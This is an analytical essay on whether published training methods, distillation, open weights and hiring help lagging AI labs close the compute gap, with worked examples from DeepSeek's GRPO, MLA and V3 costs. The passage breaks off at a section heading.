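A researcher who studied nine GPT-3-like models from 2020 to 2022 estimated that published hyperparameters save about 8 percent of the compute needed to replicate such a model, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent. For GPT-3, that is roughly $440,000. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, based the settings of its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. The researcher's best guess is that this saved EleutherAI two weeks, and that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved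 it two months.

EleutherAI also had to build its own collection of text, the Pile. The lack of ready-made data and processing code delayed its model by perhaps four weeks. Meta later trained its own GPT-3 replica partly on text from the Pile, so EleutherAI's work probably saved a much richer company some effort.

The developers of these nine models almost always disclosed architectures and hyperparameters, but five of the models came without training code and only one came with its full dataset. Code alone would not have been enough, because each company has to design its training around its own hardware. A run on thousands of chips needs software that divides the model among them and recovers when one fails. It also needs engineers who can tell from a rising loss whether to wait or restart.

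Papers also seldom report failures, although these are what readers with little compute would most like to know about. DeepSeek's report on R1 is an exception. It describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned: grading each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and a tree search like those in game-playing programs. DeepSeek adds that others might still get them to work, but a university group with money for one serious attempt had good reason to try something else first.

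### Copying without a paper, and with one

The academics who built RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months without its paper. They had only a few hints about AlphaFold 2's design. They knew that its network predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from aligned sequences of related proteins, and that it used attention and a component designed to treat rotated copies of a molecule alike.

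They trained their own program on 64 graphics chips for four weeks. Epoch AI puts this at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of what it estimates for AlphaFold 2. (The figure appears to assume the slower of the chip's two 16-bit speeds. At the faster one, RoseTTAFold would have taken about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2.)

OpenAI described GPT-3's method in some detail in 2020, yet about two years passed before anyone openly released a comparable model. A single training run cost millions of dollars, and few organisations had both the money and the engineers. So a cheap system with a secret method spread faster than an expensive one with a published method. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a paper is most useful to developers who can already afford to apply its method.

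Reasoning models spread quickly too. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. It withheld the training recipe and hid o1's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, and other labs produced reasoning models at about the same time. Ho cautions that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the four-month gap may understate its lead. Still, strong labs evidently didn't need a paper from OpenAI to build reasoning models.

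DeepSeek did publish its recipe. In the simplest version, a pre-trained model makes a group of attempts at each problem and a program checks the answers. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm then calculates an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage attempt i. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce.

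Small groups could afford to use this recipe. TinyZero, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared within days of R1 and applied the recipe to a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and check its own work for under $30 of compute, though a model with half a billion parameters did not learn to do this. TinyZero reproduced the effect that R1's report describes, but only on a very narrow task.

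DeepScaleR, another, more ambitious Berkeley project, used about $4,500 of reinforcement learning to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 29 to 43 percent, slightly above the preview version of o1. However, DeepSeek had already trained the starting model on R1's outputs. Both projects also relied on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for the expensive pre-training. The published recipe helped these groups a lot, but only because other developers had released weights to use it on.

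Nobody reproduced all of R1 this way. DeepSeek released the weights and described the method but withheld the training data and code, and Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing parts.

DeepSeek's R1 report provides the most useful comparison between having a recipe and having access to a model. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, much as an outsider with a good budget might have done after reading the report. The model scored 47 percent on AIME. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. That model scored 72.6 percent and cost far less to train. For a developer who only wanted a good small model, R1's outputs were much more valuable than its recipe. But DeepSeek needed the recipe to produce R1, and copying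 R1's outputs would not have produced a model much better than R1.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation is the strongest rival to publication as an explanation for the success of lagging labs. American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A student model that imitates a teacher's worked solution learns from every token, and its developer doesn't have to run all the failed attempts that reinforcement learning involves.

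Ho, of Epoch AI, guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, but he finds the size of the saving hard to pin down. The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched others with several times more pre-training compute on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and with at least hundreds of times more on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Ho suspects that such gains are partly specific to the tests. There is broader evidence from Olmo 3, a fully open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Ho also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

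(Ho describes R1's distilled models as trained on output probabilities, but DeepSeek's report describes ordinary training on generated text. That matters because an outsider can buy the text.)

The students get worse as they get smaller, and at different rates on different tests.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
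| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but very little of it on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A lab that advertised only the MATH result could seem much closer to the leaders than it was.

Several leading labs say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a huge scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around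 its access restrictions. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to ThePrint.

Anthropic claims that these labs' advances "depend in significant part" on what they extracted. The number of exchanges alone doesn't establish that. Ho, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax could have collected over 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in the dataset DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks MiniMax's total could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, so its recorded use of Claude looks too small to explain much of its success, whatever it got from other American models.

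The accusers also have a commercial interest and have published little of the underlying evidence. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the newest allegations, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rest largely on anonymous sources. The evidence that the practice is widespread is better. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found companies and universities routinely using American models' output as training data.

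Published methods make the output of leading labs' models more useful to a lagging developer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, acting as the reward model in reinforcement learning, and that labs used Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. To use Claude in either way, a developer must already know how to run reinforcement learning. Ho likewise doubts that a lab can acquire broad reasoning ability by distillation alone, without large-scale trial and error of its own.

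A leader can also restrict access to its models, but not to a method it has already published. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. A cut that size would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million. Distillers may switch to other companies' models, though. IBTimes UK repeats reports that Anthropic's measures pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic doesn't promise the measures will last.

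It also cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. His estimate may be hard to test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese labs lost access to rented chips at about the same time as the crackdown, so either could be the cause of any slowdown.

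### Weights and people

Released weights give a lagging developer the most for the least effort, but leading developers also use them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies now build products on Chinese open models.

Weights and published methods complement each other for a small group doing research, as DeepScaleR shows. Somebody else's weights are less useful to a company that wants to build the next leading model. The study of GPT-3-like models concluded that releasing weights sped up work on applications but probably not the development of more advanced models, because developers who could afford to train more advanced models already had better ones than those released. That may have changed now that open models are closer to the best. Even so, a developer with only the weights can't see what data and training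 steps produced them, and may have to guess when training a larger model from scratch.

Hiring is the best way to get what papers leave out, because an experienced researcher knows which experiments failed and what a healthy training run looks like. But lagging developers have to bid against richer employers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people do move from leading labs to lagging ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but each hire helps only one lab, while a published paper is available to all of them.

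Some analysts hardly consider published research when they explain how Chinese labs keep up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models. Neither group includes published American methods, though nearly every model a Chinese lab trains depends on some of them. Leaving them out is reasonable in an analysis of what Washington could still restrict, but it would be misleading in an account of how the labs reached their current capabilities.

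### Can any of this make up for ten times less compute?

Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might close the gap. It could invent methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or distill their models. He doubts that any one of these would be enough, or even all three together, although he doesn't rule it out.

He grants that scarcity gives labs with less compute a reason to take risks on new, efficient designs, whereas a leader may hesitate to commit an enormous training run to an untested idea. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. He points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

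Ho argues that copying doesn't much favour developers with less compute, because leaders can copy them too. But if leaders make most of the important discoveries, as his first argument implies, laggards have more to copy than leaders do. The effects would cancel only if each group's discoveries were about equally valuable to the other, and Ho gives no reason to think they are.

His point about the three months that a new training run takes is also weaker than it seems. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's own best guess, it improves by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. That delay puts the follower at a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the tenfold difference in compute.

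He also cites economics research that found a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. He says this isn't directly comparable. A firm's market value doesn't measure how much compute it saves by reading a rival's paper.

The tenfold gap may understate how far each lagging developer is behind, because Ho's figure compares Anthropic's spending in 2025 with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which is 19 times Zhipu AI's annual R&D compute in the table above and 29 times MiniMax's. The leaders' budgets have since grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, some of it to serve customers, and that its compute spending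 is growing fourfold a year. The tenfold figure may be more accurate for larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which have more money than MiniMax or Zhipu AI.

Ho mostly judges the three approaches separately, but savings in compute multiply. Suppose that access to the leaders' methods cuts the compute a laggard needs by a factor of three, and that distillation cuts it by another factor of three, which is within Ho's "several". Together they would cut it by a factor of nine, nearly enough to cover a tenfold gap. The true figure is probably lower because the two overlap. A student model trained on R1's solutions already has some of what R1's recipe would have given it, though DeepScaleR's improvement from 29 to 43 percent shows that the recipe can still add something afterwards. If the combined factor were six, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had 60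 percent of it, and a lab with a thirtieth as though it had 20 percent.

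## Do leading labs gain from methods that others publish?

Leading labs read the same papers as everyone else, and they don't have to publish in return. A lab that publishes little can use the improvements that others publish while sharing few of its own with rivals. Whether publication helps leading labs or developers with less compute more therefore depends partly on who publishes.

### Leaders, laggards and universities

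Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a laggard. In one year, the leader discovers methods that triple effective compute, the laggard discovers different methods that multiply it by 1.5, and universities publish others that also multiply it by 1.5. Assume that these gains multiply together and are the same at every compute budget, and that only the discoverer of an unpublished method can use it.

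| Who publishes, besides universities | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers | 6.75x | 6.75x | 10 |
| Only the leader | 4.5x | 6.75x | 6.7 |
| Only the laggard | 6.75x | 2.25x | 30 |
| Neither | 4.5x | 2.25x | 20 |

The universities' methods help both developers equally, so they don't change the ratio. The ratio falls by a factor of 3 if the leader publishes and rises by a factor of 1.5 if the laggard does. The leader does best when it keeps its own discoveries secret and the laggard publishes, which is roughly how OpenAI and DeepSeek have behaved since 2023.

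The table assumes that the leader doesn't already have the laggard's methods, which may be wrong. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. If the leader already has an equivalent method, the laggard's paper helps only the other laggards.

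Google is the clearest case of a leader that published and then lost ground. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google's AI labs had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google had published in 2017, and by 2023 it had the largest known run, GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 7 × 10²⁴ for Google's PaLM 2. Many other developers had the same paper and didn't overtake anyone, but OpenAI also had a partnership with Microsoft that gave it the money and chips to use the method.

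DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a lab with less compute that publishes its own inventions. Epoch AI cites two of them, multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimization, as examples of great research taste. Both save memory, the first when a model is running and the second during training.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a language model reads a token, it calculates a key, which is used to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information that later tokens can use. Every layer does this separately in many parallel "heads". The model stores the keys and values in memory, in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Long conversations can fill a chip's memory well before they use up its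 computing capacity.

Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, stores a compressed version. It works in three steps:

1. The model multiplies the token's internal representation, h, by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector, c = W_D h.
2. It stores c, along with one small key that records the token's position and that all the heads share.
3. When a later token needs the information, two more matrices expand c into keys and values for every head, k = W_K c and v = W_V c.

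Training adjusts all three matrices, so the model learns a compression that keeps the information the heads use. The software can also merge the expansion matrices into neighbouring calculations, so it never has to compute the full keys and values.

DeepSeek gave V3 128 attention heads. Ordinary attention would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 for the compressed vector and 64 for the shared key, or 576 in all, which is 57 times fewer. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 gigabytes with ordinary attention, five times what one of the chips DeepSeek used can hold, and 7 gigabytes with MLA.

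But few leading developers still used ordinary attention by then. Meta had already switched its Llama models to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key and a value. With eight shared key-value pairs, each the same size as V3's, the cache would hold 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. For a developer starting from that design, MLA would cut the cache by a factor of 3.6 rather than 57.

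In 2019 a Google researcher had published a more drastic version of the same idea, multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one key and one value. Josephson notes that the benefit wasn't obvious because the first tests used small models, where memory was not a major concern. The method became important as models grew, and Google's PaLM and the open models Falcon and StarCoder all used it. A published method can thus go unused for years until some readers have models large enough to need it.

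The Decoder reports that DeepSeek-V2, which used MLA, cost 42.5 percent less to train than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, had a key-value cache 93.3 percent smaller, and could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time. V2 also used DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, which the earlier model lacked, so these gains didn't all come from MLA. MLA was probably responsible for much of the smaller cache but little of the cheaper training.

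MLA therefore saves the most money for companies that serve many users. A leading lab with a hundred million customers can save more with it than a university group that trains and tests a model for a paper.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), almost a year before R1 came out. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

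In PPO, the model being trained answers a question and a reward model scores the answer. At each token, a value model predicts the likely final score. The advantage is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

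GRPO drops the value model. Its prediction is the average score of a group of answers to the same question, as in the advantage formula for R1 given earlier. For each token, the algorithm then tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

- A is the advantage.
- ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer.
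- The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops the model from changing too much in one step.
- KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

For example, if ε is 0.2 and an update raises the probability of a token in a good answer from 0.50 to 0.60, then ρ is 1.2. Raising the probability further in that step would not increase the algorithm's objective.

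*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO's saving over PPO as keeping two copies of the language model in memory instead of three. In practice the saving can be larger than that suggests, because GRPO removes the value model, which has to be trained. A model in training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the optimizer's records, while a model that only runs takes about 2. If each model has 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 112 gigabytes each for the main and value models and 14 each for the reference and reward models, for a total of 252 gigabytes, compared with 140 for GRPO.

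In exchange, developers using GRPO have to generate more text. An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same question, so developers often sample far more answers per question than they would with PPO. In its original experiment, DeepSeek used about 144,000 math questions and sampled 64 answers per question. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, from 82.9 to 88.2 percent. These gains measure the value of reinforcement learning in general, not how much GRPO adds over PPO.

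GRPO probably favours small developers more than MLA does. A group with a few chips may not have enough memory for a value model, whereas a leading lab can buy more chips or split the models across several. OpenAI also invented PPO and had years of experience with it. It announced its reasoning model o1 only seven months after DeepSeek published GRPO, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GRPO influenced o1.

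Publication also benefited DeepSeek, because other researchers started to improve GRPO. The algorithm in effect takes an ordinary average over the tokens in an answer. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces this with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values. For example, the ordinary average of 1, 1, 1 and 16 is 4.75, but their geometric mean is 2. DeepSeek can adopt refinements like this one without funding the research, but so can OpenAI, which didn't have to publish anything to receive them.

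### What 2.788 million GPU-hours bought

DeepSeek-V3 made these methods famous because it seemed so cheap to train. DeepSeek reports that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the final stages of training took 5,000.

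Josephson compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a published count for the same kind of run, about 30.84 million H100 hours. Both models were trained on similar amounts of text, and in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the other open models of its time.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
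| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| FLOP per chip-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |

Josephson attributes V3's efficiency to MLA, mixture-of-experts and mixed-precision training, which does much of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers. The table suggests that mixture-of-experts reduced the training cost by far the most. DeepSeek's chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's, but V3 needed one-eleventh as much because it used one-eleventh as many parameters for each token. Low-precision arithmetic probably helped make up for the H800's slower connections. The comparison also makes DeepSeek look a little better than it should, because mixture-of-experts was already well known when Meta chose a design without it.

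The 2.788 million hours and the $5.6 million figure calculated from them leave out earlier research and experiments. They also leave out the training of V2, in which DeepSeek had tried out both MLA and its version of mixture-of-experts, and of the R1 models that helped teach V3 to reason. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) write in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that DeepSeek's models needed "only a fraction" of their closed rivals' training costs, but that holds at most for the final run.

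The figure of about 2.8 million GPU hours is a better estimate of a follower's costs than of DeepSeek's. A developer who had read the report, had comparable data and engineers, and got everything right the first time could expect to pay for about that many hours. DeepSeek also had to pay for working out how to use them.

### What DeepSeek had read

Most of V3's main components have ancestors in other companies' papers:

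- Google published the Transformer and, also in 2017, the modern form of the mixture-of-experts layer.
- Researchers at Nvidia and Baidu published mixed-precision training, which DeepSeek extended to 8-bit numbers.
- Meta researchers published the form of multi-token prediction that inspired V3's, in which the model learns to predict more than just the next token.
- Zhuiyi, a small Chinese company, published rotary position embeddings. MLA uses them in the small key that all the heads share.

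DeepSeek improved on several of these methods. For example, it found a way to spread work evenly among the experts without the extra penalty term that earlier designs needed. But the 11-fold saving over Llama comes mainly from an idea that one of the richest companies in the world had published seven years earlier. This is strong evidence for the catch-up view when a leader publishes.

DeepSeek benefited from methods that Google published years ago, when Google was open about its research. Google can now benefit from DeepSeek's papers while disclosing little about its own best models. If leading labs keep withholding their methods, the labs behind them will gradually run out of older discoveries to build on.

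### Who has adopted DeepSeek's methods?

Meta, an American company with abundant compute, said it hoped to use DeepSeek's advances. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed them on a call with investors in January 2025, just after DeepSeek had wiped nearly $1 trillion off American and European technology stocks. *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts ‘really big year’ in AI* (Griffin, 2025) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" and had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems". He added that this was how the industry works, whether or not the competitor is Chinese.

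In the transcript from Meta (2025), Mark Zuckerberg treated learning from other developers' releases as routine. He said that there was "a lot to learn from releases from basically everyone who does something interesting", and that Meta would keep incorporating it while making its own contributions. He still expected heavy spending on infrastructure to be a major advantage, partly because Meta has to serve billions of people.

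These remarks show that Meta intended to use DeepSeek's work, but not that it did. Zuckerberg also had an obvious reason to present DeepSeek's discoveries as something Meta could use, because shareholders wanted to know whether a low-cost rival had made Meta's enormous budget hard to justify. Llama 4, which Meta released that April, was its first model family to use mixture-of-experts. This suggests DeepSeek's influence, but Meta could have taken the idea from Google's papers and may have chosen it before V3 appeared. Llama 4 kept grouped-query attention instead of adopting DeepSeek's MLA.

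Companies that publish technical reports leave a clearer record of the methods they use. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, uses MLA and closely follows V3's overall design. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with GRPO, and Mistral used a modified version of it for its first reasoning model, Magistral. Among companies with far more compute, Microsoft used GRPO for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small model with open weights. The university projects that cheaply reproduced parts of R1's results also relied on the published recipe.

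Outside engineers also made MLA easier to use. Red Hat, a software company, says its staff helped add MLA support to vLLM, a free program for running language models. Red Hat claims the new version can generate three times as much text from DeepSeek's models as the previous one, with ten times the memory capacity. This helps anyone who wants to run those models, whether or not they could afford to train one.

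We know much less about the leading closed labs. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use grouped-query attention instead of MLA. This is rare evidence of OpenAI's design choices, but its flagship models may be quite different. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seldom say which methods they use, so we can infer almost nothing from their silence about DeepSeek's. If we think there is a 50 percent chance that a lab uses GRPO, and that a lab using it would say so only one time in twenty, its silence lowers our estimate to about 49 percent.

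The confirmed adopters of MLA and GRPO are thus mostly other Chinese labs, open-weight developers and academics. We would expect this if DeepSeek's papers mainly helped other developers behind the leading labs, but also if the leading labs had adopted both methods without disclosing it. Only the leading labs' own records could show whether they did.

### Whose ideas were in the largest models of 2023?

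Before the leading labs became secretive, outsiders could trace methods more systematically. Cottier and colleagues took the ten language models with the most training compute among those that had public documentation in June 2023. They checked which of 26 innovations each model used and which company had first published each one.

In that period, methods clearly spread from the leading labs to other developers. Google's 14 innovations accounted for 55 adoptions, OpenAI's 5 for 19, and Meta's 3 for 13. Google trained only one of the ten models, PaLM, since the study counted DeepMind separately. Even if PaLM used all 14 Google innovations, other developers made at least 41 of the 55 adoptions. OpenAI trained none of the ten models, so other developers made all 19 adoptions of its methods. Three of the ten models came from Chinese companies (Baidu, Huawei and Inspur).

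Leading labs have also adopted methods from developers with fewer resources. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA both used rotary embeddings, which came from Zhuiyi, a company with far fewer resources than Google. In the small-scale experiments described earlier, rotary embeddings had the same effect as using about 1.4 to 1.9 times as much compute. Google could apply that multiplier to one of the largest training runs in the world. Zhuiyi's paper became famous, but the company never trained a model of that size. Google's adoption of the method didn't change the compute ratio between the two companies, but Zhuiyi lost the small advantage it had before publication.

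Cottier and colleagues warn that these counts have serious limits. Adopting the Transformer counts the same as adopting a minor optimizer, and the list of innovations is somewhat arbitrary. Removing just one of them, prompting a model with examples, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. The study also had to leave out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little about them was public. The counts can't include methods that companies kept to themselves, so the study describes only the open part of the field.

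A recount today would have to include DeepSeek, whose methods were too recent for the original list. The results for China would also differ. In the 2023 study, papers from Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent received far fewer citations per author than those from Google or Microsoft. By 2025, academics in Texas and Virginia were writing reviews of a Chinese company's techniques, and its rivals were building on its architecture. But researchers would have even less information about the leading models than Cottier and colleagues had.

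Epoch AI argues that most notable innovations still come from organizations with a lot of compute. If so, leading labs have less to gain from papers by developers with less compute than those developers would gain from reading the leading labs' research. Leading labs could still gain more in practice, because the other developers' papers are the ones that anyone can read.

### Universities as a supplier

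Cottier and colleagues excluded innovations that came only from universities, so their figures don't measure how much industry gains from academic research. One of the methods they excluded was Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models. Researchers at Stanford led the development of FlashAttention, which shortens large developers' training runs and, like Adam, is free for leading labs to use.

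In the simple example at the start of this section, university research left the compute ratio between developers unchanged. In reality, such research may favour one side, depending on which methods academics have enough compute to study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and found that academic labs produced about 65 percent of the most compute-intensive ones (the top quarter for their time) in the early 2010s but about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters in 2022, companies working alone released 16 and universities working alone released one.

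Hardware is part of the explanation. In 2021 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams that included industry researchers reported using chips with five times the total computing power of academic teams' chips. As a result, academics moved towards research that needs less compute. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10 percent rise in compute-related terms was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8 percent.

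Academic methods tested on only a few chips could be more useful to developers with less compute, since such methods are more likely to suit a small budget. But a leading lab can test whether a method still works at a hundred times the scale and keep the result private. The academics who invented the method may never learn whether a commercial model uses it.

Academics have also turned to studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT (Google's early open-weight language model) and its relatives grew from 20 to 65 in two years. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies release models partly so that outsiders will test and improve them. If hundreds of researchers find better ways to train or run a company's model, the company benefits at little expense. Competitors can read the same papers, but they may have to adapt the results to a different architecture.

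By early 2024, the exchange of methods between leading labs and other researchers had become less equal. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that leading companies had asked some employees to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic still published its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Josh Albrecht, of the AI company Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia".

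Leading labs gain researchers from universities as well as ideas. Epoch AI observes that researchers often leave universities for companies with far more compute, taking with them whatever they haven't yet written down. A university may train a researcher for five years and then lose what they know to a lab that will never publish it.

DeepSeek's papers have reopened reinforcement learning research to academics. The Berkeley projects that followed R1 show how cheap useful experiments have become. Some university groups will find improvements and publish them, and a leading lab can then try them on models that those groups could never afford to train.

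## How do developers respond when methods become public?

A developer that reads about a better training method can keep the savings, train a larger model, or spend the money on something else. It may also change how much research it does and what share it publishes. These reactions can strengthen or reverse the effect the method would have had if everyone had kept their old budgets and plans.

### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

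After DeepSeek released its cheaply trained models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox in reply: people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Epoch AI also expects spending on compute to rise, but it distrusts the analogy because efficiency raises demand much more in some markets than in others. For example, more efficient use of water has often raised consumption, while better fuel economy has mostly just made driving cheaper.

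According to Epoch AI, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else that money can buy, such as human labour. This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch to a product when it gets cheaper relative to the alternatives. If it is above 1, they switch enough to spend a larger share of their money on the product. If it is below 1, they buy more of the product but spend a smaller share on it.

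Suppose a company has a fixed budget of $100 million a year and spends $10 million of it on AI and $90 million on staff. A published method then halves the compute needed for each unit of AI work, and the price of that work halves too. In the standard model, the ratio of AI spending to staff spending changes by a factor of 0.5^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and staff. The company therefore spends more on AI if σ is above 1 and less if σ is below 1.

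| Elasticity (σ) | Spending on AI | AI work bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.3 million | 1.5x | 0.7x |
| 1 | $10 million | 2x | 1x |
| 2 | $18.2 million | 3.6x | 1.8x |

Epoch AI expects an elasticity above 1 because AI may be able to do a growing share of the work people do now. Pay for that work makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, while spending on computing hardware makes up about 0.6 percent. If AI could do every job, spending on compute might grow a hundredfold relative to the economy.

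The history of ordinary computers supports that forecast less well. American spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, then fell back, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as few people want a second phone. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, its market could become saturated too, and more efficient methods would then reduce spending on compute.

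Spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency doesn't reduce spending, but spending might have grown for other reasons, and perhaps would have grown even faster if methods hadn't improved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that AI companies put the savings from better methods into training stronger models. On that view, a cheaper way to train last year's model doesn't reduce a leading lab's budget.

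### Whose budget grows

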